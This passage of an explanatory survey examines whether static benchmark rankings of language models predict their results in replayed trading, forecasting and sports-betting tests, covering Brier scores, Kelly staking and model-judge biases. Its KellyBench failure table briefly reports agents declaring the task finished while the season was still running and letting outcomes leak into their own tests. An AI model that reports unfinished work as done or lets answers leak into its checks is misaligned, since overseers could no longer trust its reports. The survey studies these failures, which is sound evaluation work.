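| Replay after the cutoff | Very unlikely | Usually a few months | Only if their cutoffs are early enough |
| Replay before the cutoff, real names | Likely for large companies | Many years | Yes, but they may remember it |
| Replay before the cutoff, disguised | Less likely, but hard to rule out | Many years | Yes, with the same doubt |

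Replaying prices from the months after a model's training cutoff avoids most of the memory problem and still allows repeated runs, but the replay soon goes out of date. Wang's 2026 period began after the cutoffs of only three of the six models, and later models will probably be trained on data covering all of it. Researchers can also train a model only on text from before a chosen date, but this gives little information about the commercial models people want to compare.

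### A static test and 150 trading episodes

Replays also let researchers check whether a static score predicts trading results across different markets. In *Learning to Trade Like an Expert*, Pan and Liew (2026) tested models on 210 multiple-choice questions about trading decisions and then on 150 replayed trading episodes. The questions came from textbooks and past market data.

Each episode lasted 25 trading days. Every day, the model received a description of the market and its account, then chose one of nine positions, from a large bet on a fall to a large bet on a rise. Prices rose in 50 episodes, fell in 50 and were mixed in the other 50.

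Pan and Liew also trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on similar questions. Their full method combines checked answers, extra variants of each question and a reasoning template called CORA, while the basic method uses none of the three. CORA has the model describe the market, set a goal, compare the options and then act. The table leaves out one version that always picked the same position and has no published returns. Exposure is the average size of the position as a multiple of the account.

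| Model | Correct answers | Average return | Rising | Falling | Mixed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.1% | 10.6% | 45.8% | −14.5% | 0.3% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 12.0% | 21.3% | 14.6% | 0.3% | 0.82 |
| Trained Llama, full method | 82.4% | 7.6% | 43.7% | −21.7% | 0.9% | 1.70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.0% | 7.1% | 10.5% | 9.8% | 0.9% | 0.68 |
| Trained Llama, without extra question variants | 76.7% | 3.1% | 22.4% | −13.4% | 0.2% | 0.96 |
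| Qwen3-8B | 71.9% | 6.3% | 10.7% | 8.1% | 0.2% | 0.87 |
| Trained Llama, basic method | 71.0% | 1.4% | 27.6% | −14.3% | 0.2% | 1.22 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 0.4% | 20.1% | −19.4% | 0.6% | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | 6.2% | 24.6% | −4.9% | −1.0% | 1.11 |

The rank correlation between correct answers and average return is 0.85 over all nine models, with a 95% interval from about 0.43 to 0.97. For the six models that Pan and Liew didn't train, it is 0.89, and a random order would produce a correlation at least that high only about one time in 60. Both figures are far above the correlation of 0.054 between Arena scores and stock results in LiveTradeBench.

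Much of the correlation comes from comparing large models with small ones. DeepSeek, Claude and GPT-5.1 did better than the three small untrained models on both measures. If the order within each group of three were random, the expected correlation would still be 0.77. The results are therefore little help in choosing between two leading models. DeepSeek answered only two more questions correctly than Claude, so Claude's higher return is also weak evidence that static accuracy and trading ability diverge.

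The static test also resembles the trading task, since both use similar market descriptions and multiple-choice answers. A high correlation therefore supports testing trading decisions directly rather than relying on Arena votes or general exams. But a panel of three language models settled most of the static test's answers, and human experts reviewed the questions on which the panel disagreed, so the answer key wasn't based on profits.

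The missing trading costs matter less. Llama 3.1 8B changed its positions by a total of 285% per episode, and Claude by 55%. A cost of 0.1% of the amount traded would reduce Llama's return by about 0.3 percentage points and Claude's by less than 0.1, and would not change the order of the nine models.

Market exposure is a more serious problem. DeepSeek gained 45.8% in rising episodes and lost 14.5% in falling ones, as a trader who mostly bets on rising prices would. Claude made money in both, so it must often have bet on falls. This table recalculates the correlation with static accuracy for different ways of measuring returns:

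| Measure of return | Nine models | Six models not trained by Pan and Liew |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Rising episodes only | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Falling episodes only | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Mixed episodes only | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| All, with rising episodes counted twice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All, with falling episodes counted twice | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| All, divided by average exposure | 0.63 | 0.77 |

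Static scores correlate strongly with returns across all three types of market combined, but much more weakly within each type. A live test of the same models that happened to run in a rising market might have shown almost no correlation. Combining the types helps because a model that habitually bets on rising prices makes money in some episodes and loses it in others.

The cancellation is incomplete, though. The fully trained Llama gained 43.7% in rising episodes and lost 21.7% in falling ones, which was enough for third place overall. The 0.85 figure also depends on equal numbers of rising and falling episodes, which real markets don't guarantee.

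The choice of episodes may also have made trading easier, because Pan and Liew sorted them by how prices moved over the full 25 days. Suppose a share rises 20% over an episode and typically moves 2% a day. It will be up after five days about 84% of the time, so a model that follows the early trend will usually be right. In randomly chosen weeks with independent daily moves, the same rule would have no advantage.

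Memory of past prices could produce a similar correlation. The price data run from 2010 to 2025, so the models may have learned many of the outcomes in training. Pan and Liew kept future prices out of the prompts, but their sample market description names Tesla, which could help a model recall the stock's history. Larger models may remember more prices and also answer more benchmark questions correctly, which would link the two scores even if the models had no trading skill. DeepSeek's losses in falling markets count against this explanation, since a model that remembered those falls could have bet on them. Randomly chosen episodes from after every model's training cutoff would test both objections.

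## Forecasting and betting tests with many repeated decisions

In Pan and Liew's replays, a static test predicted trading results fairly well once the results covered 150 short episodes. Forecasting tests cover even more cases. Models estimate the probabilities of hundreds or thousands of future events, such as elections, price changes and football results, so one lucky guess has little effect on a model's score. Most of these tests aren't sequential, but they can show whether static rankings predict judgement under uncertainty. Betting tests also require models to decide how much to risk.

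### The Brier score

Forecasting tests usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. If a model gives an event the probability p, and the outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is

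(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The first part is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Counting correct predictions doesn't have this property. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a 60% chance. One forecaster answers 60% and another answers 100%. Both expect the event to happen, so they are right equally often, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40.

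### Accuracy and static rankings on ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on questions whose answers were not yet known. Its market questions came from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and its dataset questions came from public statistics. One dataset question was whether the number of protests in Niger would rise by at least 10%.

Models with higher Arena scores made more accurate forecasts. Across 17 models, the correlation between Arena score and Brier score, where lower is better, was −0.68 (95% interval about −0.87 to −0.30). Models trained with more computing power were also more accurate, but the correlation with Brier score (−0.67) was only just significant.

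LiveTradeBench found the opposite tendency on Polymarket, where models with higher Arena scores earned somewhat less. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from the same site, so the type of event is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The difference may be partly because ForecastBench tested a much wider range of models, from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On its fitted line, the Brier score improves by 0.03 for every 100 Arena points. Two leading models five points apart would differ by only 0.0015, so even this fairly strong relationship is little help in choosing between them.

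In these 2024 results, the best model scored 0.122, the general public 0.121, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, 0.096. Models have improved steadily since. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports scores of 0.131 for GPT-4 and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, released two years later, against 0.081 for superforecasters. These scores adjust for question difficulty, so they aren't comparable with the 2024 scores.

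By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The p-value for the leading system, from Cassi AI, was 0.41, so the data gave no good reason to think it less accurate. But the human forecasts all date from 2024, and the institute warns that its statistical comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection more forcefully, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer.

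Cassi's system searches for news and combines forecasts from several models, so it cannot be ranked as a single model. Its success is weak evidence about whether static rankings still predict accuracy.

### Accuracy without an advantage over the market

ForecastBench's main leaderboard also allows models to use the market's forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A model can therefore rank high on market questions by copying a good forecast.

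*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, the benchmark's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

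Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It finds that models add almost no information to a liquid market's price, and that the amount doesn't grow with scale. Static rankings may therefore predict a model's accuracy without predicting whether its forecasts add information beyond the market price.

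### How many predictions it takes to beat the market

Small advantages need many forecasts to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, define a model's edge as the market's Brier score minus the model's, so a positive edge means the model was more accurate. For an event with true probability q, a market price b and a forecast p, the variance of the edge is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². To have an 80% chance of detecting an average edge of a, an evaluator needs about

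n = (2.487 / a)² × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

predictions. If q is 0.5 and forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 percentage points, this is about 0.139 / a². Detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 predictions, and detecting 0.01 takes about 1,400. For edges between 0.003 and 0.008, the number is between 2,200 and 15,500.

The formula is a mathematical result, but the edges of 0.003 to 0.008 and the paper's entire leaderboard come from a simulation. The leaderboard entries have names such as "claude-opus-4-5", but no language model made any of the forecasts. The introduction describes the results as a live evaluation, although according to the results section, live scores will follow in a later version.

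The number of predictions needed also depends heavily on the 15-point assumption. The margins of error in the simulation imply that most of its agents differed from the price by only about 7 points. With those margins of error, detecting the same edges would take roughly 500 to 2,300 predictions.

A forecasting test can reach both ranges. ForecastBench releases 500 questions every two weeks, whereas confirming a strategy with an information ratio of 0.5 takes about 31 years of trading. But questions about the same event provide less evidence than independent ones. Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Prophet Arena, covers 72,136 yes-or-no markets on only 1,367 events, 76% of which are in sports.

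### Accuracy and profit on Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena gives every model the same news and market prices and asks for probabilities. A fixed rule then bets $1 on each market, on whichever side looks cheaper given the model's forecast. An average return of $1.00 would break even. Yang and colleagues tested 23 models and highlight five:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average return on $1 |
|---|---|---|
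| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.805 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.899 |

The most accurate of the five models lost the least, and the least accurate lost the most. The rank correlation between accuracy and return is 0.7, but a random order would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in nine. Yang and colleagues also chose the five models to cover a range of performance, which makes a high correlation more likely. The order of the middle three models is uncertain because the returns have margins of error of 4 to 10 cents.

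GPT-5 was about as accurate as the market but still lost almost 6 cents per dollar. The rule requires a bet even when a model agrees with the price, so small disagreements that are mostly noise cost as much as large ones.

A less accurate forecast can also earn more. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the market price implies 60%. One model forecasts 59% and another 95%. The first forecast is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score, but it is just below the market price, so the rule bets against the event and gets back an average of $0.75 per dollar bet. The second forecast is far too high, but because it is above the price, the rule bets on the event and gets back an average of $1.17 per dollar.

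### Why a good forecaster can still lose money

Real bettors don't have to stake the same amount every time. In 1956, John Kelly worked out which stake makes money grow fastest over a long series of bets. If a $1 bet wins r dollars with probability p, the best fraction of the account to stake is

f = (r × p − (1 − p)) / r

At even odds, where r is 1, a bettor with a 55% chance of winning should stake 10%.

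Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, use a version of Kelly's result that shows when forecasting skill becomes profit. Suppose the market prices an event at probability q, an agent believes p, and the truth is t. At fair odds, a Kelly bet multiplies the agent's money by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. The average growth per bet, in logarithms, is therefore

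t × ln(p/q) + (1 − t) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

We can measure how far any probability x is from the truth with

D(x) = t × ln(t/x) + (1 − t) × ln((1 − t)/(1 − x))

D is zero when x equals t and grows as x moves away from it. The growth formula then simplifies to

growth = D(q) − D(p)

An agent's money grows only if its forecast is closer to the truth than the market's. The table shows three agents betting on events that have a 55% chance of happening but that the market prices at 50%.

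| Agent's forecast | Kelly stake | Growth per bet | Typical result after 100 bets | Growth per bet at a quarter of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 0.5% | +65% | 0.2% |
| 58% | 16% | 0.3% | +37% | 0.3% |
| 65% | 30% | −1.6% | −80% | 0.5% |

The agent at 65% is right that the market's price is too low, and each bet earns it an average of 3% of its account. But it stakes so much that a typical series of wins and losses ruins it. When it stakes a quarter as much on the same forecasts, it makes money and does better than its two more accurate rivals.

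D(q) is the same for every agent, so if several models made full Kelly bets on the same events at fair odds, the more accurate models would have higher expected growth, even if all of them lost money. A static ranking that predicted accuracy would then also predict the order of returns. The two orders can differ when models choose different events to bet on or stake different amounts, and static tests rarely measure those choices.

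### A football season in KellyBench

KellyBench tests forecasting and staking together. It replays the 2023–24 season of the Premier League, England's top football division, in about 120 matchdays. On each matchday, the agent sees the fixtures and bookmakers' odds and can bet on the result or the number of goals. It then receives the results and new player statistics. It also has match data since 1993 and can write programs to make predictions. The agent uses its tools 500 to 1,000 times over a full season.

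KellyBench is sequential, unlike the forecasting tests. Grady and colleagues ran five models with five seeds each. The log loss gap in the table compares each model's probabilities with the market's on the bets that model placed. A positive gap means the model was less accurate than the market.

| Model | Average return | Best seed | Worst seed | Average bets | Log loss gap | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
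| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | 34.1% | −32.9% | 115 | 0.016 | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | 21.5% | −44.7% | 202 | 0.016 | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 | 0.054 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | 33.7% | −100% | 360 | 0.068 | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 | 0.080 | 12.7% |

All five models lost money on average, and only three of the 25 seeds made a profit. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% made winning harder. If a bookmaker treats a bet as an even chance, the bettor needs to win almost 53% of such bets to break even.

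Agents could still have avoided these losses easily. They had to place at least one bet per matchday, but it could be a penny. An agent that bet only those pennies would have broken almost exactly even, ahead of every model's average. In one GPT-5.4 seed, the agent switched mainly to penny bets after finding that its predictions were slightly worse than the market's, but in most seeds the agents kept betting without an edge.

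Less accurate models lost more, as expected from the growth formula. The order by log loss gap matches the order by return, apart from the tie at the top. Losses also depended on stakes. At full Kelly stakes and fair odds, GPT-5.4's gap of 0.016 over 115 bets would have lost it about 84% of its money. It lost only 7.9% because it usually staked much less.

### KellyBench's order and static rankings

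KellyBench's ranking is more repeatable than most trading results. The returns published for individual seeds imply a reliability of about 0.8 for the five-seed averages, compared with a little under 0.5 for single seeds. Running each model only once would therefore have considerably weakened any observed correlation with static scores. These figures cover only one season.

Pairwise tests support a rough division of the models, not a full ranking. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did significantly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, but neither pair had a clear winner. GLM-5 differed significantly only from Claude. Grady and colleagues warn that these tests may overstate the evidence because all the seeds bet on the same matches.

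KellyBench doesn't include static scores for the five models. General rankings in early 2026 usually had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro close together at the top, followed by GLM-5 and then Kimi K2.5. The rank correlation between these rankings and KellyBench's would range from 0.3, if Gemini is first and Claude second, to 0.9, if Gemini is third.

Gemini is the main exception. It finished behind GLM-5, and three of its five seeds went bankrupt, although another earned 33.7%. The other four models finished in the order that such a ranking would suggest, apart from the near-tie between GPT-5.4 and Claude. With only five models, this is weak evidence that static rankings predict sequential decisions, but it doesn't show that they fail to.

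### What went wrong in the 25 seeds

Grady and colleagues also counted the mistakes that agents made. A seed can appear in several rows.

| Failure | Seeds, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| No general method for newly promoted teams | 22 |
| Consistently wrong probabilities for draws or unlikely winners | 22 |
| Failed to use the betting tools correctly | 13 |
| No Kelly or other principled stakes when betting | 9 |
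| Declared the task finished while the season was still running | 8 |
| Wrote code for Kelly stakes but never used it when betting | 7 |
| Never retrained the prediction program | 7 |
| Let outcomes leak into the program's tests or predictions | 7 |
| Lost all its money | 6 |

Some failures, such as the poor estimates for draws, would show up in an ordinary statistics test. Others appear only when an agent has to act on its own work over many steps. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for Kelly stakes, which would earn full marks in a coding test, but it never managed to use the function when betting. A badly formatted command then accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

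GLM-5 also failed to fully act on its own diagnoses. In one run, it wrote three reports that correctly blamed its losses on using a fixed 25% estimate for draws and overestimating home teams, but corrected neither error. In another, it noticed on the first day that its program had no data on Luton, a newly promoted team. It stopped betting on Luton but kept losing money on the other two promoted teams.

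Seeds that kept adapting during the season lost 11.1% on average, partly adaptive ones lost 49.6%, and those that never changed lost 70.0%. Adaptation may have helped, but the stronger models also adapted more often, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of adapting from that of model strength. The most profitable Claude seed never adapted. Leaked data had inflated its program's practice return to 9,858%, but cautious stakes seem to have protected it from the consequences.

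Look-ahead leakage could also affect the main results, since the season ended before every model's training cutoff. GPT-5.4 correctly recalled that Manchester City had won the opening match 3–0, but followed its prediction program because the rules required it. Grady and colleagues found no sign that agents used such memories to choose bets. The heavy losses support this finding, although an agent could have used its memories badly.

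### The expert rubric and returns

Results over one season depend a lot on luck, so Grady and colleagues also scored the strategies themselves. People with experience at betting funds wrote a rubric with 45 criteria worth up to 52 points. For example, an agent gets one point for full Kelly stakes and two for fractional ones, and one point for treating promoted teams separately. Grady and colleagues published only four of the criteria so that the benchmark stays useful for longer.

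Claude had the highest score, at 26.5%. Rubric scores and returns had a rank correlation of 0.8 across the five models, which a random order would reach about one time in 15. Across individual seeds, the link was moderate and statistically significant. About 8% of seeds with 11 to 18 rubric points went bankrupt, compared with about 55% of those with five or fewer. The rubric's design accounts for part of this link, because it rewards careful stakes, which prevent bankruptcy.

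Giving Claude the rubric in advance raised its score to 55.0%. Its average return over three seeds was −0.7%, compared with −11.2% without the rubric. Claude's returns normally varied by about 24 percentage points from seed to seed, so three seeds can't establish that the rubric helped. Giving Claude a collection of more than 30 research papers didn't improve its results, with or without a change of harness.

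A human specialist who spent a week on the task scored 73.1% on the rubric and earned 5.1%. The specialist placed only 39 bets, and this strategy would lose money 38% of the time by the specialist's own probabilities. A researcher with no experience of sports betting lost 4.3%. A standard football model from the 1990s lost 15.4%, which was a smaller loss than those of three of the five language models. These are single results from the same season, so the small gap between the researcher and GPT-5.4 means little. The rubric scores are clearer evidence that the models could have done better with the data they had.

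### Forecasting stock prices

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also tests models on shares, but scores their forecasts instead of their profits. A model looks up prices and news for a company in the S&P 500 and predicts the share's return over the next one to 126 trading days. A forecast in the wrong direction scores zero, and one in the right direction scores up to 100, depending on how close it is to the actual return.

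They trained two small models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, for this task. On 396 test tasks from May 2025 to June 2026, training raised the larger model's score from 27.4 to 54.7, ahead of GLM-5.3 (52.4), Claude Fable 5 (48.0) and GPT-5.6 (45.5). Without the training, both small models were far behind all three. General ability therefore seems to have helped, but task-specific training more than made up for having less of it, so a general ranking would have been a poor guide to which model scored highest.

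Guo and colleagues selected the 396 tasks knowing the outcomes, and kept only those where the evidence available at the time pointed towards what later happened. An investor can't choose stocks that way, so for the last test period, March to June 2026, the researchers also report scores on all 412 candidate tasks, of which 130 had passed the selection. The momentum rule in the table uses only past price trends.

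| Forecaster | 130 selected tasks | All 412 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, 30 billion parameters | 54.2 | 35.2 |
| Trained model, 8 billion parameters | 46.5 | 25.9 |
| Momentum rule | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 38.6 | 26.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.2 | 25.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.1 | 19.3 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the ranking carried over only partly. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.83, and the only change in order is that the smaller trained model fell from second place to fourth. The selection affected the scores more than the order and made every forecaster look much more skilled than it was.

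The order of the leading models depended more on the period. GLM-5.3 was the best of the three over all the selected tasks but the worst in the last period. From the first period to the last, the three models' scores fell by roughly 15 to 45 points, while the momentum rule's score hardly changed. Memory could explain the drop, because the three models came out between June and August 2026 and may have learned about the earlier periods in training. The trained models, which appear to build on a model released before the first test date, lost only 2 to 3 points.

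Unlike the Brier score, the scoring rule also rewards exaggerated forecasts. Suppose a share is equally likely to rise 6% or fall 4%. Its expected return is 1%, but a forecast of 1% would score about 14 on average, while a forecast of 6% would score 50. Guo and colleagues criticize the untrained models for predicting moves much smaller than the real ones, but a careful forecaster would also predict small moves, because most of a share's movement is unpredictable. About 80% of the improvement from training came from better forecasts of the size of moves and about 20% from getting the direction right more often, so a high score may not lead to better investments.

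## Scoring the decisions as well as the profit

Forecast scores and trading returns both depend on what happens after a decision. An evaluator can also score the decision itself, using only what the model knew at the time, the limits on its account and the reasons it gave. Luck affects these process scores much less than it affects returns, but they can still measure the wrong thing.

### A good bet that loses

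Suppose one investor pays $200 for an 80% chance of receiving $300, and another pays $200 for a 50% chance of the same prize. The first bet gains $40 on average and the second loses $50. There is still a 10% chance that the first investor loses and the second wins. When their results differ, the worse bet finishes ahead one time in five.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result reveals nothing new about what the decider knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked students to rate a man's choice between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they gave the choice to gamble an average of 7.5 when it won and −6.5 when it lost, although they knew the odds. They gave the choice to take the $200 an average of 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

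Another of their experiments, about risky surgery, had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* repeated part of it with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. They rated decisions 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success than after a failure. The bias also appeared among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

Outcomes are fair evidence when the person who made a decision may have known something that the person judging it doesn't. For example, a fund manager's profit could reflect private research. This matters less in tests of language models, because the evaluator can keep every prompt, tool result and reply. What the model learned in training is the main thing missing from those records.

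### Scores that don't need the result

Limits are the easiest to check. If a model may put at most 15% of its account into one asset, a program can search the account records for violations.

Stated probabilities are harder to score one at a time, because a 70% forecast can be right even if the event doesn't happen. Some errors are visible immediately, such as giving an event a 70% chance and its opposite 40%. Otherwise, the evaluator needs many forecasts to check whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This check uses outcomes, but it uses enough of them for luck to average out.

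An evaluator can also compare the size of a bet with the model's forecast. By Kelly's formula, staking 30% of an account at even odds is right for a 65% chance of winning, so a model that forecast 55% bet too much, even if it won.

*CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) found a similar mismatch in portfolios. Its agents regularly chose allocations that didn't follow their own analysis. The paper measured this gap at 0.30 in a year-long replay and 0.23 in a four-week live test. The model with the best process scores didn't have the best Sharpe ratio.

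Checking how models use evidence takes more work. In AStockArena, the test of 13 models on Chinese shares, Liu and colleagues examined 1,070 decision points at which models traded. They listed the key facts in the news and company announcements available at the time, without looking at the model's report or later prices. Two authors with a background in finance then checked each trade against the evidence. A model failed if, for example, it bought a share because of rising revenue and ignored large losses in the same document.

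The models had evidence problems at 66.7% of their trading points. Counting misreported trades and errors about the account raises the figure to 73.0%. Both figures include a small share of cases that the records couldn't settle. Claude Opus 4.5 earned the highest return, 10.8%, and had problems at 68.3% of its trading points.

Liu and colleagues also replayed the accounts without the trades flagged for evidence problems, and returns rose by 8.9 percentage points on average. But this removed a large share of all trading, so part of the gain may come from trading less. The flags identify bad trades only if removing the flagged trades raises returns more than removing the same number at random.

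### Five models in matched setups

*LiveMACE* describes LiveMACEBench, which compares process scores with returns over the same days. Qwen3-Max, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro traded six cryptocurrencies and 17 American shares from 13 April to 13 May 2026. Each account started with $10,000 of simulated money, and the models made decisions every four hours.

Each model ran in five setups at once, with a separate account for each. The base setup has ten tools for tasks such as checking prices, searching for news and trading. The tools setup adds a search over 295 more tools. The memory setup lets the model save short lessons and look them up later. The rules setup adds hard limits and softer client preferences. In the collaboration setup, one copy of the model acts as a manager who can consult up to five specialist copies.

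| Setup | How the process score works | Who marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 55% average mark for relevance, efficiency, coverage and faithfulness to the evidence; 20% relevance of the tools found by searching; 15% share of valid calls; 10% share of calls to tools that exist | A language model for the first part, a program for most of the rest |
| Memory | Average mark for looking up lessons at the right time and for using them | Three language models |
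| Rules | Share of decision rounds within all hard limits × average share of the six preferences met | A program |
| Collaboration | Average of role diversity and evidence integration | A program |

The two parts of the collaboration score are

role diversity = (u − 1) / 3 × min(1, (1 − p) / 0.2)

evidence integration = ½ × (b / a + (b − 1) / (a − 1))

Here u is the number of specialist roles the manager consulted, out of the four that count, and p is the share of its calls to those roles that went to the most-consulted one. The number of specialists whose evidence the manager accepted is a, and the number of those it cited in the final decision is b. With only one specialist, role diversity and the second part of evidence integration are zero.

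The next table shows each process score with the return from the same account:

| Model | Base return | Tools | Memory | Rules | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 0.894, 5.7% | 0.762, 2.0% | 0.634, 5.7% | 0.265, 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.1% | 0.789, 7.1% | 0.680, 1.8% | 0.847, 5.8% | 0.806, 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | — | 0.497, 2.1% | 0.872, 3.5% | 0.738, 6.0% |
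| Grok 4.20 | −2.1% | 0.760, 7.8% | 0.855, 0.8% | 0.751, 3.1% | — |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.8% | 0.864, 2.6% | 0.742, 0.3% | 0.612, 4.4% | 0.516, 2.4% |

The dashes mark two runs that the researchers excluded. In Gemini's run, the simulator kept displaying old positions after a trade, so Gemini repeatedly placed the same trade. Grok's run was incomplete because some of its replies contained huge numbers of repeated tool calls, 1,363 in one case. Excluding Grok's run is awkward for a test of process, because a process score should reflect this kind of failure.

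Grok had the highest return in the tools setup and the lowest tool score. The rank correlation between process score and return is −0.8 for tools, −0.5 for memory, −0.1 for rules and 0 for collaboration. With four models, a random order would give −0.8 or lower one time in six, so these figures don't show that better process either raises or lowers returns.

The return rankings also depend on the setup. The four models with results in both setups rank in exactly the opposite order with tools as in the base setup, over the same month and with the same assets. Each model had one account per setup, so the reversal could be due to the tools or to luck.

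### How often the rankings changed

*LiveMACE* compares how stable the two kinds of ranking are by counting reversals. A reversal occurs when two models swap places from one daily observation to the next. Each day's rankings use all results up to that day.

Some reversals would happen even if the models were equally good. If the gap between two accounts changes by an independent random amount each day, the chance that they swap places between day n and day n + 1 is arctan(1/√n) / π. That is 25% after the first day and about 6% after a month. The last column adds up these chances for all pairs of models and all days.

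| Setup | Reversals in return ranking | Reversals in process ranking | Expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 21 | 0 | 17 |
| Memory | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| Rules | 19 | 8 | 29 |
| Collaboration | 29 | 2 | 17 |
| Total | 88 | 15 | 87 |

The return rankings changed about as often as they would have if all the models had been equally good. Small lasting differences could still exist, because the expected number of changes is an average and the real count could easily differ from it. The process rankings changed far less often, which is good evidence that the models consistently differed in whatever these scores measure.

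This stability shows reliability, at least within one month and one harness, but not validity. A ranking of models by how many words they write would probably be just as stable, but it wouldn't measure their judgement.

A manager that consults one specialist and cites that specialist's evidence automatically gets a collaboration score of 0.25. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.265, so it must usually have worked this way. But its instructions were to consult most specialists only when it was worthwhile, so GPT-5.4 may have followed them well and still come last on this score. Its return was 2.5 percentage points higher than in the base setup, although that could be luck.

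As a measure of investment skill, the rules score has a similar problem. One client preference discourages going two decision rounds in a row without a trade, but the heaviest traders in Zhu and colleagues' replay did worst. A high score shows that a model did what its client asked, which is valuable but different from investing well.

### Language models as judges

The tool and memory scores also depend on the language models that assign them. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) lists known biases of such judges, including a preference for their own writing and for long or stylized answers. In one of its examples, two judges checked the same database transfer and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The judge that had first seen a false warning attributed to an expert gave the transfer 0.70 and failed it, while the other gave it 0.99.

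*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) tested decisions about when to intervene and found that a model judge gave its highest rating to the system with the worst outcomes. That system recommended too many interventions, in long, confident prose. The result comes from a single task, but a model judge could also overrate a trading agent that writes persuasive reasons for needless trades.

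Self-preference doesn't seem to explain LiveMACEBench's results. The main judge of tool use was a Qwen model, and it gave Qwen3-Max the highest average mark, but a DeepSeek judge put the four models in the same order. The three memory judges were versions of GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, which were also contestants. Once the scores were adjusted for how high each judge marked overall, no judge scored itself more than about 0.02 higher than the other two did.

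Model judges can still agree because they share a bias, such as favoring fluent explanations, so comparing their labels with careful human labels is a better check. In AStockArena, GPT-6 Pro matched the final human labels 93.8% of the time on average after seeing a few labeled examples. Model judges may therefore be adequate for narrow factual questions, such as whether a report contradicts its source.

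A judge's marks can also depend on what it is shown. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites evidence that language models, like people, judge past events differently once they know the outcome, so evaluators should hide later prices from the judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) concludes that seeing earlier marks compromises a judge's independence. The judges for LiveMACEBench's second rules score, which measures how well models explain their compliance, see the program's verdict before they give a mark.

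### The delay test

Yu and colleagues tried to separate decisions from luck without a judge. For each model in LiveTradeBench, they calculated what the account would have earned with its holdings from k days earlier. With qᵢ as the units held of asset i and pᵢ as its price, the delayed return on day t is

r(t, k) = Σ qᵢ(t − k) × (pᵢ(t+1) − pᵢ(t)) / Σ qᵢ(t − k) × pᵢ(t)

They combine these daily returns into a cumulative return, CR(k), by multiplying the values of 1 + r(t, k) from day k to day T − k − 1 and subtracting 1. T is the length of the test. The result of the delay test is

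Δ(k) = CR(k) − CR(0)

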